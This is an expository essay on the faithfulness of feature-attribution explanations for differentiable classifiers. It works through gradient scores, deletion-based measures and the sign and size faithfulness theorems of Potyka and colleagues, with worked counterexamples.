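# Faithful explanation of differentiable classifiers over continuous inputs

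## What is being explained, and what faithful means

A classifier assigns an input to one of several classes. Banks use classifiers to decide on loans, and hospitals use them to flag patients at risk. The larger ones have too many parameters for anyone to tell from them why a particular applicant or patient got their result. Researchers have built methods that explain a single prediction, often with a list of the input's features and a number for each. An explanation is faithful when it agrees with what the model computes, whether or not people find it convincing.

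Researchers widely agree that explanations should be faithful, but they have not agreed on a definition of the word. One of the more tractable cases is a classifier that takes real numbers as inputs and has a gradient at every input, because calculus applies to it. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) proposes definitions for this case, one for the sign of a feature's score and one for its size.

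### The classifier, its gradient and its scores

A differentiable classifier is a function C that takes k real-valued features, x = (x₁, …, xₖ), and returns a probability for each class. C_y(x) is the probability of class y, and the probabilities sum to 1. C is given, and how it was trained does not matter here. Neural networks usually first compute an unbounded number for each class, called a logit, and then convert the logits into probabilities. With two classes, a single logit z is enough, and the probability of the positive class is C(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

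Take an invented model of heart-disease risk with two features, systolic blood pressure x₁ in mmHg and fasting blood glucose x₂ in mmol/L:

z(x) = −11 + 0.05x₁ + 0.6x₂

For a patient with a pressure of 140 and a glucose of 6, the logit is −11 + 7 + 3.6 = −0.4 and the probability is 0.401. The gradient is the list of partial derivatives, one per feature, each giving the rate at which the output changes as that feature alone increases. In a logistic model, the derivative of the probability is the feature's weight times C(1 − C), which is 0.240 for this patient. So the gradient is 0.0120 per mmHg for pressure and 0.144 per mmol/L for glucose. One extra mmHg should add about 0.0120 to the probability, and the exact increase is 0.0121.

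The gradient of the logit is the pair of weights, 0.05 and 0.6, for every patient, but the gradient of the probability varies. At a pressure of 200 and a glucose of 10, the probability is 0.993 and both derivatives are about 36 times smaller than before, because the probability levels off as it approaches 1.

An attribution method is a rule that gives each feature of an input a numerical score for its effect on the output. This definition is loose enough to include a rule that gives blood pressure a 1 and glucose a 0 for every patient. It also includes the gradient score, which uses the partial derivatives as scores. The gradient score is a sensitivity score, which describes how the output would respond to a change in a feature. A contribution score instead divides among the features the difference between the patient's output and the output at some reference input. Our patient's logit is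 1.6 higher than that of a reference patient with a pressure of 120 and a glucose of 5. Pressure accounts for 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 of this difference and glucose for 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Pressure therefore has the smaller sensitivity score but the larger contribution score, and both scores are correct because they measure different things.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

People judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them, which is a different property from faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual grounds. If it is plausible but unfaithful,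 the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. A similar problem arises in lending, where US law requires a lender who turns down an applicant to state the "principal reasons". In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out that an unfaithful notice could give an innocuous reason when a protected characteristic had decided the matter.

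Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. They also reject human-supplied labels, which record what the model should have done, because a wrong prediction needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one does. Checking whether users make better decisions doesn't test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions accompanied by highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. The problem persists with newer models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people found language models' explanations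 of their own answers persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

A model's "reasoning" is harder to define. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rely on unstated assumptions, including that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Anyone who treats the classifier as a function C makes a version of this assumption. The gradient depends on C alone, so two networks with different weights that compute the same function everywhere get the same gradient scores. Agreement on a test set is a much weaker condition, because two smooth functions can pass through the same finite set of points with quite different slopes. Faithfulness to C therefore includes faithfulness to its behaviour between the data points, which may be untested.

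Formal definitions can also admit explanations that are uninformative. In *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019) defined an explanation as valid if the model's label can be predicted from it. But their framework treats the explanation as a function of the input and the label, so an explanation that only repeats the label is valid. (They also assume a discrete set of inputs, to keep the information theory simple.) *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes the more general point that an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still uninformative. A useful definition has to relate the explanation to something other than the output the reader already has. For language models' self-explanations, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's output on related inputs.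 This does not make plausibility a criterion, because the observer is predicting what the model will output, whether or not it is correct. It is hard, however, to decide which inputs count as related.

### Deleting words

Researchers who worked on text had a natural answer, namely the same text with some words missing. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets, turned it into two measures. Both apply to a rationale R, a set of words that supposedly supports the prediction. Write x∖R for the text without those words and x_R for those words alone, and let y be the class that the model predicts for the full text:

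comprehensiveness = C_y(x) − C_y(x∖R)

sufficiency = C_y(x) − C_y(x_R)

High comprehensiveness means that the model's confidence drops when the words are removed, and low sufficiency means that it stays high when only those words are kept. If a method produces scores instead of a set of words, DeYoung and colleagues either take the k highest-scoring words, where k is the average length of the human-marked rationales in that dataset, or average each measure over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words.

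Suppose a sentiment classifier is given the text "a superb and brilliant film". Its logit for "positive" starts at −1, gains 3 if the text contains "superb", "brilliant" or both, and gains 0.5 if it contains "film". The full text has a logit of 2.5 and a probability of 0.924.

| Rationale | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
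| superb | 0.924 | 0.881 | 0.000 | 0.043 |
| film | 0.881 | 0.378 | 0.043 | 0.547 |
| superb, brilliant | 0.378 | 0.881 | 0.547 | 0.043 |

"Superb" has a comprehensiveness of zero because "brilliant" keeps the prediction unchanged when "superb" is removed. "Film" is therefore the better one-word rationale by comprehensiveness, though "superb" is much better by sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between these two measures, and between each of them and a third that checks predicted changes in output. They do not consider the reversals measurement errors. A rationale can mean that the prediction depends on these words or that these words are enough for it, and requiring only that the rationale be accurate does not settle which. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, had already called this requirement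 "vague and incomplete".

The measures did at least separate faithfulness from plausibility in practice. On ERASER's movie reviews, attention weights (the numbers with which a network mixes information from different words) matched the passages marked by humans better than LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on perturbed copies of the input. Attention scored 0.417 on a precision-recall measure, and LIME scored 0.280. But LIME's words had higher comprehensiveness, at 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for randomly chosen words. Comprehensiveness is a deletion test, so it may favor LIME, which also finds its words by removing words. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, likewise found that methods based on masking generally did better than gradient methods on a masking test.

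Even in text, deletion tests can give a model inputs unlike any it was trained on. Masked language models train with roughly 12 to 15 per cent of words hidden, as Madsen and colleagues note, whereas a deletion test may hide any number of words, up to all of them. They address this by fine-tuning the model on randomly masked text, so that its training covers such inputs. Both ERASER measures are still used, for instance in *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection.

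### Why deletion has no counterpart for real numbers

The heart-disease model C takes two numbers, so it cannot run on a patient whose blood pressure is missing, whereas a text with a word missing is still a text. According to *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), removing features requires a second function F. This function takes an input and a set S of features, ignores every feature outside S, and agrees with C when S contains every feature. Only the last condition ties F to C, and infinitely many functions meet it. The 26 explanation methods reviewed in the paper build F in many ways: some replace the removed features with zeros, some average over a distribution of values, and some train a separate model for each set of features. A deletion score on such data therefore depends on both C and the choice of F.

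The most common choice is to replace the feature with a fixed value that stands for absence. But that value has to come from the feature's own range, so, as *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) observes, nothing distinguishes a missing feature from one that happens to have that value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of blood sugar, where zero is fatal even though it looks like a neutral default. In the invented model above, setting our patient's glucose to this fatal value lowers the risk from 0.401 to 0.018.

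Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of photographs and gave them to a trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. With half of each image blacked out, its predictions shifted towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which suggests that it was classifying the pattern of black squares. The shift largely disappeared when they used a vision transformer and dropped the patches outright, as one drops words from a sentence. They could do this because a vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches and accepts a smaller set. A model that expects k numbers doesn't allow any to be dropped, and even in a transformer the pixels inside the remaining patches all keep some value.

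A perfect stand-in for absence would still leave most of the question unanswered. A word is either present or absent, so one comparison covers both states. A blood pressure of 140 can change to 141, 139, 180 or 90, and the model may respond differently each time. The "soft" versions of the ERASER measures, which *Disagreeing Rationales* also reports, perturb words by degree according to their weights instead of deleting them, but the scale still runs from present to absent. Blood pressure has no such end point, and it can rise or fall from its current value.

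### What a definition has to fix

Without deletion, a definition of faithfulness for continuous inputs must state which comparisons it uses. It must first specify which patient's output is changing, and whether that output is the logit or the probability. Raising the pressure by 1 mmHg adds 0.05 to every patient's logit, but it changes the probability by 0.012 for one patient and 0.0003 for another. A method that is exactly right about the logit can therefore be quite misleading about the probability.

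When the function is nonlinear, the accuracy of a gradient score's prediction depends on the size of the change. If our patient's pressure rises by 60 mmHg, the gradient score predicts an increase of 0.721, which would put the probability at 1.12. The true increase is 0.530. Comparisons of gradient scores across features also depend on units. If glucose is measured in mg/dL instead of mmol/L (1 mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL), its gradient score falls from 0.144 to 0.008, below that of pressure, although the model makes the same predictions.

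Contribution scores also need a reference, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes choosing one as deciding what counts as a feature's absence. Raising the reference patient's pressure from 120 to 135 cuts the contribution of pressure from 1.0 to 0.25, so glucose, still at 0.6, becomes the larger contributor. Lenders face the same choice. Shanklin and colleagues report that the official interpretation of the US rules on credit notices gives two example methods. One compares the applicant with the average of those who only just passed, and the other with the average of all applicants. The two methods can give different reasons.

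Definitions of faithfulness can also differ in the directions of change they consider. A definition might cover changes to one feature at a time or to several together, and only increases or also decreases. It might allow any combination of feature values or only those that occur in real patients. A score that is right about each feature separately can be wrong about a joint change if the features interact in the model.

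The remaining choice is how strong the guarantee should be. Potyka and colleagues require each input to have some neighbourhood, of unspecified size, in which the sign of a score is correct. Others might want a stated region in which the explanation never fails, or accept a small average error over random changes, which allows a few large errors. Jacovi and Goldberg argued against classifying explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation is an approximation and will deviate from the model somewhere, so they suggested measuring degrees of faithfulness, possibly for particular neighbourhoods of inputs.

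### Inputs that are only roughly continuous

All of this assumes that inputs can change by small amounts, but many inputs have a smallest possible change. A grey pixel usually takes one of 256 values, while *Feature Squeezing* (2017) notes that neural networks treat their input as continuous. The gradient therefore describes changes, such as a thousandth of a step, that no image file can store. If a guarantee that holds "within some distance" is applied only to integer pixel values, it becomes empty when that distance is less than one step, because no other pixel value lies within it and any score satisfies the condition. One step is small for a single pixel, about 1/255 of the range, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) shows that in a linear model with enough inputs, changes too small to register in any one input can add up to a large change in the output. Medical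 and financial records also come in whole units, but one unit is usually tiny compared with the differences that matter.

Text is discrete, even though a language model represents each word as a vector of real numbers and has a gradient with respect to that vector. Only finitely many of the possible vectors correspond to words. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) therefore takes gradients at points close to real words. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) adds that moving the vectors of all the words in a sentence at once can produce a sentence with a very different meaning. Potyka and colleagues count word occurrence and integer pixels as discrete data, and they attribute the noisy gradients that others had reported on text and images to this discreteness.

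## When the sign of a score is faithful

Gradient scores predate the definitions of Potyka and colleagues by more than a decade. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues proposed explaining a two-class prediction by the gradient of the positive class's probability at the input. They read each entry's sign as the direction the prediction would move if the feature increased slightly, and the entry's absolute value as how strongly the feature influences the prediction.

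They tried this on a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA. The model's features were counts of 142 molecular substructures. On 4,512 test compounds, nine of ten substructures known to cause mutations had mainly positive gradients, and all five known to counteract them had mainly negative ones. The gradients even picked up an exception. Epoxides usually make a compound mutagenic, but in almost all the steroids that contained them their gradients were just below zero, and chemists had already established that steroids are immune to epoxides. (Because the features were counts, the gradients described adding a fraction of a substructure, which no chemist can do.)

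These results depend both on the model having learned the chemistry and on the gradient describing the model. Baehrens and colleagues wrote that the gradient follows the model "precisely by definition". This is nearly true of the sign, but we need to define faithfulness to see where it fails.

### Local and global faithfulness

Let C(x) be the probability of the class in question and Sᵢ(x) the score that a method gives feature i at input x. Write x + δeᵢ for the same input with feature i raised by δ and all other features unchanged. In the terms of Potyka and colleagues, a method is locally qualitatively faithful to C if for every input x and feature i there is some distance ε > 0 such that, for every δ between 0 and ε:

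if Sᵢ(x) > 0, then C(x − δeᵢ) < C(x) < C(x + δeᵢ)

if Sᵢ(x) < 0, then C(x − δeᵢ) > C(x) > C(x + δeᵢ)

So a positive score means that small increases in the feature raise the probability and small decreases lower it, and a negative score means the reverse. A method is globally qualitatively faithful if the same inequalities hold for every δ > 0. With non-strict inequalities, the three results below would still hold, but a feature the classifier ignores could have a nonzero score.

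Their example of the difference uses one feature, x, and the classifier C(x) = φ(x²), where φ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Then C(−0.5) ≈ 0.56, C(0) = 0.5 and C(1) ≈ 0.73. Starting from −0.5, an increase to 0 lowers the probability and an increase to 1 raises it, so no single sign is right on the whole line. The derivative at −0.5 is about −0.25, and its negative sign is right for any increase smaller than 1. The local definition requires only that some such range exist, and the size of the range depends on how fast the gradient changes.

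Both definitions compare the changed inputs only with x, not with one another, so they require less than C increasing throughout a neighbourhood of x. For example, the function C(x) = φ(x + 2x² sin(1/x)), with C(0) = 0.5, has derivative 0.25 at 0. Within half a unit of 0, the probability is above 0.5 for every positive x and below 0.5 for every negative x, so a positive score at 0 is locally faithful. But C oscillates faster and faster near 0, and every neighbourhood of 0 contains intervals where it decreases.

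### Proofs for the gradient

Proposition 1 of Potyka and colleagues is that the gradient score is locally qualitatively faithful to every differentiable classifier. Let d be the partial derivative of C with respect to feature i at x. By definition, d is the limit of the ratio

[C(x + δeᵢ) − C(x)] / δ

as δ approaches 0 from either side. Suppose d > 0. Since the ratio approaches d, there is some ε > 0 such that the ratio exceeds d/2 whenever 0 < |δ| < ε. The ratio is then positive, so its numerator has the same sign as δ. An increase in the feature raises C and a decrease lowers it, as the definition requires. If d < 0, the same argument works with the signs reversed. If d = 0, the score is zero and the definition makes no demand.

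The proof does not depend on the data, so the gradient can be faithful to behaviour that a user would consider a defect. The Gaussian process classifier used by Baehrens and colleagues returns a probability of 0.5 far from its training data. At the edge of a region of negative predictions, its gradient can therefore point away from all the data, including the positive examples. Moving in that direction raises the classifier's output, although the true class is no more likely to be positive there.

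Proposition 2 concerns monotonic classifiers. For each feature of such a classifier, C either never decreases or never increases as the feature grows, whatever the values of the other features. The gradient score is then globally faithful. Suppose C never decreases in feature i, and its derivative at x is positive. Take any δ > 0. By Proposition 1 there is a smaller step η, with 0 < η < δ, for which C(x + ηeᵢ) > C(x). Going on from x + ηeᵢ to x + δeᵢ cannot lower C, so

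C(x + δeᵢ) ≥ C(x + ηeᵢ) > C(x).

The same argument applies to decreases, and to features in which C never increases.

Two-class logistic regression is monotonic, and so are some much more flexible models. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that networks built to be monotonic can approximate any monotonic function if their layers alternate between two kinds of activation. Lenders have reason to want such models. For example, Chen (2023) argues in *Can I Trust the Explanations?* that one more past-due payment should never lower the predicted probability of default.

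With three or more classes, even a linear model can fail to be monotonic. Suppose that the logits of three classes are 0, x and 2x. The probability of the middle class is 0.117 at x = −2, 0.333 at x = 0 and 0.117 again at x = 2. If w_r is the slope of class r's logit in feature i, the derivative of class y's probability is

∂C_y/∂xᵢ = C_y (w_y − Σ_r C_r w_r).

*ECSEL* (2026) derives the same formula for proportional changes in a feature. A class gains probability only when its slope exceeds the probability-weighted average slope of all the classes. In this example, that average rises from nearly 0 to nearly 2 as x grows, passing the middle class's slope of 1 at x = 0. With two classes, the average always lies between the two slopes, so the sign never changes.

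Proposition 2 holds under a weaker condition than monotonicity. The exact condition is that C be monotonic along every line on which only one feature varies. For example, the classifier φ(x₁x₂) isn't monotonic, because raising x₁ raises the output when x₂ is positive and lowers it when x₂ is negative. The gradient is still globally faithful to it, because the definition holds x₂ fixed while x₁ changes. To see that the condition is necessary, suppose the derivative along some such line is positive at a point a and negative at a point b. Global faithfulness at a requires C to be higher at whichever of the two points has the larger feature value, and global faithfulness at b requires it to be lower there.

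By Proposition 3, the score of any other locally faithful method never has the opposite sign to a nonzero gradient. To prove this, suppose the derivative at x is positive and the score is negative. Because the method is locally faithful, every sufficiently small increase in the feature lowers C. But by Proposition 1, every sufficiently small increase raises C, which is a contradiction. The same argument with the signs reversed covers a negative derivative and a positive score.

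### Scores of zero

From Proposition 3, Potyka and colleagues conclude that a locally faithful method is "qualitatively equivalent" to the gradient. This is too strong, because the definitions restrict only positive and negative scores. A method that gives every feature a score of zero at every input vacuously satisfies both the local and global definitions for any classifier. For φ(x²), this all-zero method is the only globally faithful one. From any starting point, a large enough move in either direction raises the output, so neither a positive nor a negative score can be right everywhere.

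A method can also hide the influence of a single feature. A lender could report the correct signs for income and debt, give a protected characteristic a score of zero, and still satisfy the local definition, even if that characteristic had determined the outcome of the application.

The strong version of qualitative faithfulness closes this gap. It adds a condition on zeros:

if Sᵢ(x) = 0, then C(x + δeᵢ) = C(x) for every δ with |δ| < ε,

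or for every δ in the global case. A zero then means that the feature has no effect. Under this condition something close to equivalence does hold. Where the derivative is nonzero, C changes with the feature, so a strongly faithful score cannot be zero, and by Proposition 3 it cannot have the opposite sign. It must therefore have the gradient's sign.

But the gradient may itself fail the strong version where the derivative is zero. Potyka and colleagues remark that strict monotonicity is enough to make the gradient strongly faithful, but C(x) = φ(x³) is a counterexample. This classifier is strictly increasing, yet its derivative, 3x²φ(x³)(1 − φ(x³)), is 0 at x = 0. The gradient score there is therefore zero, although every change in the feature changes the output. A function whose derivative is positive everywhere is strictly increasing, but the remark assumes the converse, which is false.

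A method that gave the feature a score of +1 at every input, including 0, would be strongly faithful for φ(x³), and so better than the gradient. No method is strongly faithful for φ(x²) at 0. A positive score wrongly implies that decreasing the feature lowers the output, a negative score wrongly implies that increasing it lowers the output, and a zero wrongly implies that the feature has no effect.

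Baehrens and colleagues had already encountered this second case. They drew three clusters of points along a horizontal axis, with the middle cluster in a different class from the outer two. At the centre of the middle cluster the gradient is zero because the class probability is at its peak. They suggested using the matrix of second derivatives there, which shows that the horizontal feature matters but correctly gives it no direction, since moving either way lowers the probability. This does not help with φ(x³), whose second derivative at 0 is also zero. Its third derivative there is 1.5, and because this is the first nonzero derivative and has odd order, its sign gives the direction. This test fails if x³ is replaced by x·e^(−1/x²), set to 0 at x = 0, because the classifier is still strictly increasing but all its derivatives at 0 are zero.

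### The cost of a repair

The gradient is strongly faithful in the local sense at an input exactly when each feature either has a nonzero derivative there or has no effect on C in some neighbourhood of that input. Requiring this at every input fixes the remark about strict monotonicity, but it excludes many classifiers, because C must then be either constant or strictly monotonic on any line where only one feature varies.

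If C is constant on some interval of the line but not on the whole line, the interval can be extended until it reaches an end point beyond which C stops being constant. The derivative at the end point is zero, because C is constant on one side of it, but C is not constant around it, so the requirement fails there. If C is constant on no interval of the line, its derivative must be nonzero everywhere. A derivative cannot change sign without taking the value zero, even if it is discontinuous, so it has one sign throughout and C is strictly monotonic.

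φ(x₁x₂) meets the requirement, because when x₂ = 0 the output is constant in x₁, and otherwise it is strictly monotonic. Any classifier with a peak or a trough along a single feature fails it, and many sensible classifiers have one. Blood pressure can be too low as well as too high. Suppose that the logit of an invented risk model is −3 + 0.002(x − 120)², where x is systolic pressure in mmHg. The predicted risk is 0.047 at 120 and 0.55 at both 80 and 160. A patient at 120 has a gradient score of zero for pressure, and reading it as "pressure does not matter" would be a serious mistake.

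One can instead accept failures at isolated inputs. If C is analytic, meaning that a power series represents it near every input, each partial derivative is either zero everywhere, in which case the classifier ignores the feature, or zero only on a set of inputs with no volume. The gradient of an analytic classifier, such as a network built from sigmoid or tanh units, is therefore strongly faithful, in the local sense, at almost every input. But local faithfulness covers only small changes. At a pressure of 121 the derivative is positive, so the score correctly implies that a slight decrease would lower the risk, but a decrease of more than 2 mmHg would raise it.

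Rounding can also turn a small derivative into zero. In the logistic model of heart-disease risk from the previous section, a patient with a pressure of 200 and a glucose of 30 has a logit of 17. The exact derivatives of the probability are tiny but positive. But in 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + e^(−17) rounds to 1, so the usual formula C(1 − C) gives zero and both features appear to have no effect. The derivatives of the logit are still 0.05 for pressure and 0.6 for glucose.

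### Other scores and other requirements

Proposition 3 is most useful for ruling out methods, such as reading the sign of a contribution score as the direction the output would move if the input increased. In the same heart-disease model, when a patient with a pressure of 110 is compared with a reference patient at 120, pressure contributes 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5 to the logit, although raising it would raise the predicted risk.

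Chen gives a condition that prevents this for any feature whose increase never lowers the model's output. If every feature of the input is at or above its reference value, Integrated Gradients and the baseline Shapley value both give such a feature a contribution of at least zero. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input. The baseline Shapley value averages the effect of switching a feature from its reference value to its input value, over all orders of switching the features.

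*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar split between size and direction in language models. It examined 116 features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break a model's internal activity into separate parts, and compared their attribution scores with the effects of steering, which means changing a feature inside the model. In the linear setting, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, correlated with the importance of features at 0.256 but with the direction of their effects at only −0.054, which is indistinguishable from zero. The weights of the linear probe, which are its gradient, correlated with direction at 0.410. In the nonlinear setting, no method correlated significantly with direction. The propositions do not predict success there, because Proposition 1 covers only changes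 that are small enough and steering makes changes of a definite size.

Sign faithfulness differs from an older requirement called Demand Monotonicity, although Potyka and colleagues treat the two as the same. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) defines Demand Monotonicity as the requirement that if a function never decreases in a feature, raising that feature's value should only increase its attribution. This concerns how the score changes from one input to another. For C(x) = φ(x), the gradient is positive everywhere and so has the right sign, but it falls from 0.25 at x = 0 to 0.105 at x = 2, which violates Demand Monotonicity. The baseline Shapley value satisfies Demand Monotonicity but can have the wrong sign. With a reference of 0, its score at x = −1 is φ(−1) − φ(0) ≈ −0.23, while the derivative there is positive.

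The requirement that a score's sign match the direction of change is rare in the literature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists seventeen axioms for attribution methods, and none requires it. The closest to the condition on zeros is Sensitivity-(a), which requires a nonzero score for a feature if the input differs from the reference input only in that feature and the two outputs differ. This axiom covers only that one comparison, whereas the condition on zeros covers every small change to the feature. Conversely, the dummy axiom requires a zero score for any feature that the model ignores. None of the eight evaluation criteria that Shanklin and colleagues analyse tests the sign of each feature's score either. The local definition allows no exceptions within its neighbourhood, but seven of these criteria average over comparisons and the eighth computes a correlation, so many right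 signs can hide a few wrong ones.

Correct signs do not show which of two features has the larger effect. Chen considers a model that separately counts payments one to two months late and payments more than two months late. Both counts should raise the predicted probability of default, so both scores are positive, but an additional payment more than two months late should always raise it more. An explanation can show this difference only if the sizes of its scores are correct as well as their signs.

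## When the size of a score is faithful

A score's size is faithful if it tells us how much the output will change. Potyka and colleagues acknowledge that there are several ways to make this precise, and they choose proportionality: a change in a feature should change the output by about that amount times the feature's score. For changes to several features at once, write h = (h₁, …, hₖ) for the changes, s for the scores at x, and h·s for the sum h₁s₁ + … + hₖsₖ. The requirement is then

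C(x + h) ≈ C(x) + h·s.

### How fast the error must shrink

If "≈" only means that the two sides approach each other as h approaches 0, then every score passes. A differentiable classifier is continuous, so C(x + h) approaches C(x), and h·s approaches 0 whatever the scores are. Even a score of 1,000 per mmHg for blood pressure would pass, because for a change of a billionth of a mmHg it predicts a change of only a millionth in the classifier's output.

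Definition 4 of Potyka and colleagues therefore compares the error with the size of the change. Write e_s(h) = C(x + h) − C(x) − h·s for the error of the scores s, and ‖h‖ for the length of h. A method is locally quantitatively faithful if, at every input,

e_s(h) / ‖h‖ → 0 as h → 0.

The first heart-disease patient has a pressure of 140 and a glucose of 6, and we raise only the pressure. The table compares the gradient score, about 0.0120 per mmHg, with a rival score of 0.0150.

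| Increase (mmHg) | Change in probability | Error per mmHg, gradient | Error per mmHg, rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12367 | 0.00035 | −0.00263 |
| 1 | 0.01207 | 0.00006 | −0.00293 |
| 0.1 | 0.00120 | 0.00001 | −0.00298 |

Both errors vanish as the change shrinks, but the rival's error per mmHg settles near −0.0030, the difference between the two scores.

Proposition 4 is that only the gradient satisfies Definition 4. Let g be the gradient at x. It satisfies the definition because C is differentiable. Now suppose that the scores s satisfy it too. Subtracting one error from the other cancels every term in C:

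e_s(h) − e_g(h) = h·(g − s).

If we change only feature i, by t, and divide both sides by t, the right side becomes gᵢ − sᵢ, which does not depend on t. The left side approaches 0 as t approaches 0, so sᵢ = gᵢ for every feature i.

Definition 4 is stronger than the condition used in the proof, because it covers joint changes as well as changes to one feature at a time. Consider φ(x₁²x₂/(x₁² + x₂²)), which is 0.5 at the origin. Both partial derivatives are 0 there, and scores of 0 predict no change, but raising both features by t raises the probability by about t/8. No scores satisfy Definition 4 at the origin, because the function has partial derivatives there but is not differentiable.

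A quantitatively faithful method always has locally faithful signs, since its scores are the gradient. It can still conflict with the strong version of sign faithfulness, under which a zero means the feature has no effect. For φ(x³) at 0, the strong version rules out a score of zero but Definition 4 requires one, so no method can satisfy both.

### Does the theorem justify the gradient?

Potyka and colleagues call a function f differentiable at x if there is a vector g, called the gradient, for which [f(x + y) − f(x) − g·y]/‖y‖ approaches 0 as y approaches 0. Definition 4 is the same condition with s in place of g, and they acknowledge that gradient scores satisfy it "by definition". The rest of Proposition 4 is the standard fact that a function has at most one gradient at a point.

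The theorem therefore restates what a gradient is. It is still useful because it shows that only one set of scores meets the requirement. But it gives no reason to accept the requirement, and similar theorems hold for other methods.

*Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024), for example, compares four ways of scoring one argument's effect on another's final strength. In such a graph, every argument has an initial strength between 0 and 1, and a formula adjusts it according to the arguments that support or attack it. Of the four scores, only the gradient satisfies the paper's version of Definition 4, and only the removal score satisfies "quantitative counterfactuality", which requires the score to equal the change in strength caused by removing the argument. That requirement is the formula for the removal score, so removal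 is unique in the same sense as the gradient.

The two requirements can even call for scores with opposite signs. In one of Kampik and colleagues' graphs, an argument of strength e supports one supporter and two attackers of a conclusion, and the conclusion's final strength is 0.5 − 0.5e(1 − e). At e = 0.7 the slope is +0.2, so a slight increase in e strengthens the conclusion. Yet removing the argument also strengthens the conclusion, from 0.395 to 0.5, so its removal score is −0.105. Kampik and colleagues write that the gradient "answers a fundamentally different question" from the other three methods.

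Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, score arguments by their effect on the gap between two conclusions, such as two possible treatments. They keep local faithfulness of signs but list it, along with counterfactuality, among the properties that distinguish methods, separately from those they think every method should have. This seems the right status for Definition 4 too.

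### When a rival does as well as the gradient

Proposition 5 is the more ambitious claim that if the scores s differ from the gradient, then e_g(h)/e_s(h) → 0 as h → 0, so the gradient's error becomes negligible compared with that of s. Potyka and colleagues conclude that any other method uses an "inferior approximation" of the classifier.

The proposition is false as stated. A counterexample is C(x) = φ(x₁ + x₂²) at the origin, where the gradient is (0.25, 0), with rival scores of (0.5, 0). If only x₂ changes, both sets of scores predict no change in C, so their errors are equal and the ratio of the errors is 1, however small the change in x₂. For example, when x₂ changes by 0.1, each error is 0.0025.

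Since s is not the gradient, e_s(h)/‖h‖ does not approach 0 as h does. Its absolute value must therefore exceed some positive number for some arbitrarily small h, but the ratio may still approach 0 in other directions. In one step of their proof, Potyka and colleagues wrongly infer that the absolute value stays above that number for all small h.

The identity from the proof of Proposition 4 gives the correct version. Fix a direction u and let h = tu, so that

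e_s(tu) = e_g(tu) + t u·(g − s).

If u·(g − s) ≠ 0, the last term shrinks only in proportion to t. The gradient's error shrinks faster, so the ratio approaches 0 as claimed. If u·(g − s) = 0, the two errors are equal at every distance. A random direction almost never satisfies this equation, but the directions people ask about often do. For example, a method that scores income correctly and debt wrongly is exactly as accurate as the gradient when only income changes.

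If h does not approach 0 along a straight line, the rival can be more accurate than the gradient. In the same example, raising x₁ by 0.01 and x₂ by 0.1 increases the probability by 0.0050. The rival predicts 0.0050 and the gradient predicts 0.0025. The rival is also more accurate at every smaller scale if the change in x₁ is the square of the change in x₂.

The gradient is still the best choice for someone who wants to limit the worst-case error over all sufficiently small changes. By Definition 4, its largest error over all changes of length r shrinks faster than r. The rival's largest error does not, because its error in the direction of g − s is roughly r‖g − s‖. In the example, the largest errors for changes of length 0.1 are about 0.0025 for the gradient and 0.025 for the rival.

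### Metres and centimetres

A change of units can reverse the ranking of gradient scores, as it did for glucose in mg/dL, and Definition 4 does not prevent this. Suppose a flood-risk model's gradient scores for a house are −0.2 per metre of height above the river and 0.01 per millimetre of rain. If height is measured in centimetres instead, the height score becomes −0.002, and rainfall ranks first.

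Both versions satisfy Definition 4 and predict the same changes. An extra half metre of height lowers the probability by about 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 in metres, or 0.002 × 50 = 0.1 in centimetres. In general, multiplying a feature's values by c divides its derivative by c, so the product of the change and the score stays the same. Definition 4 fixes this product but gives no way to compare a score per metre of height with a score per millimetre of rain.

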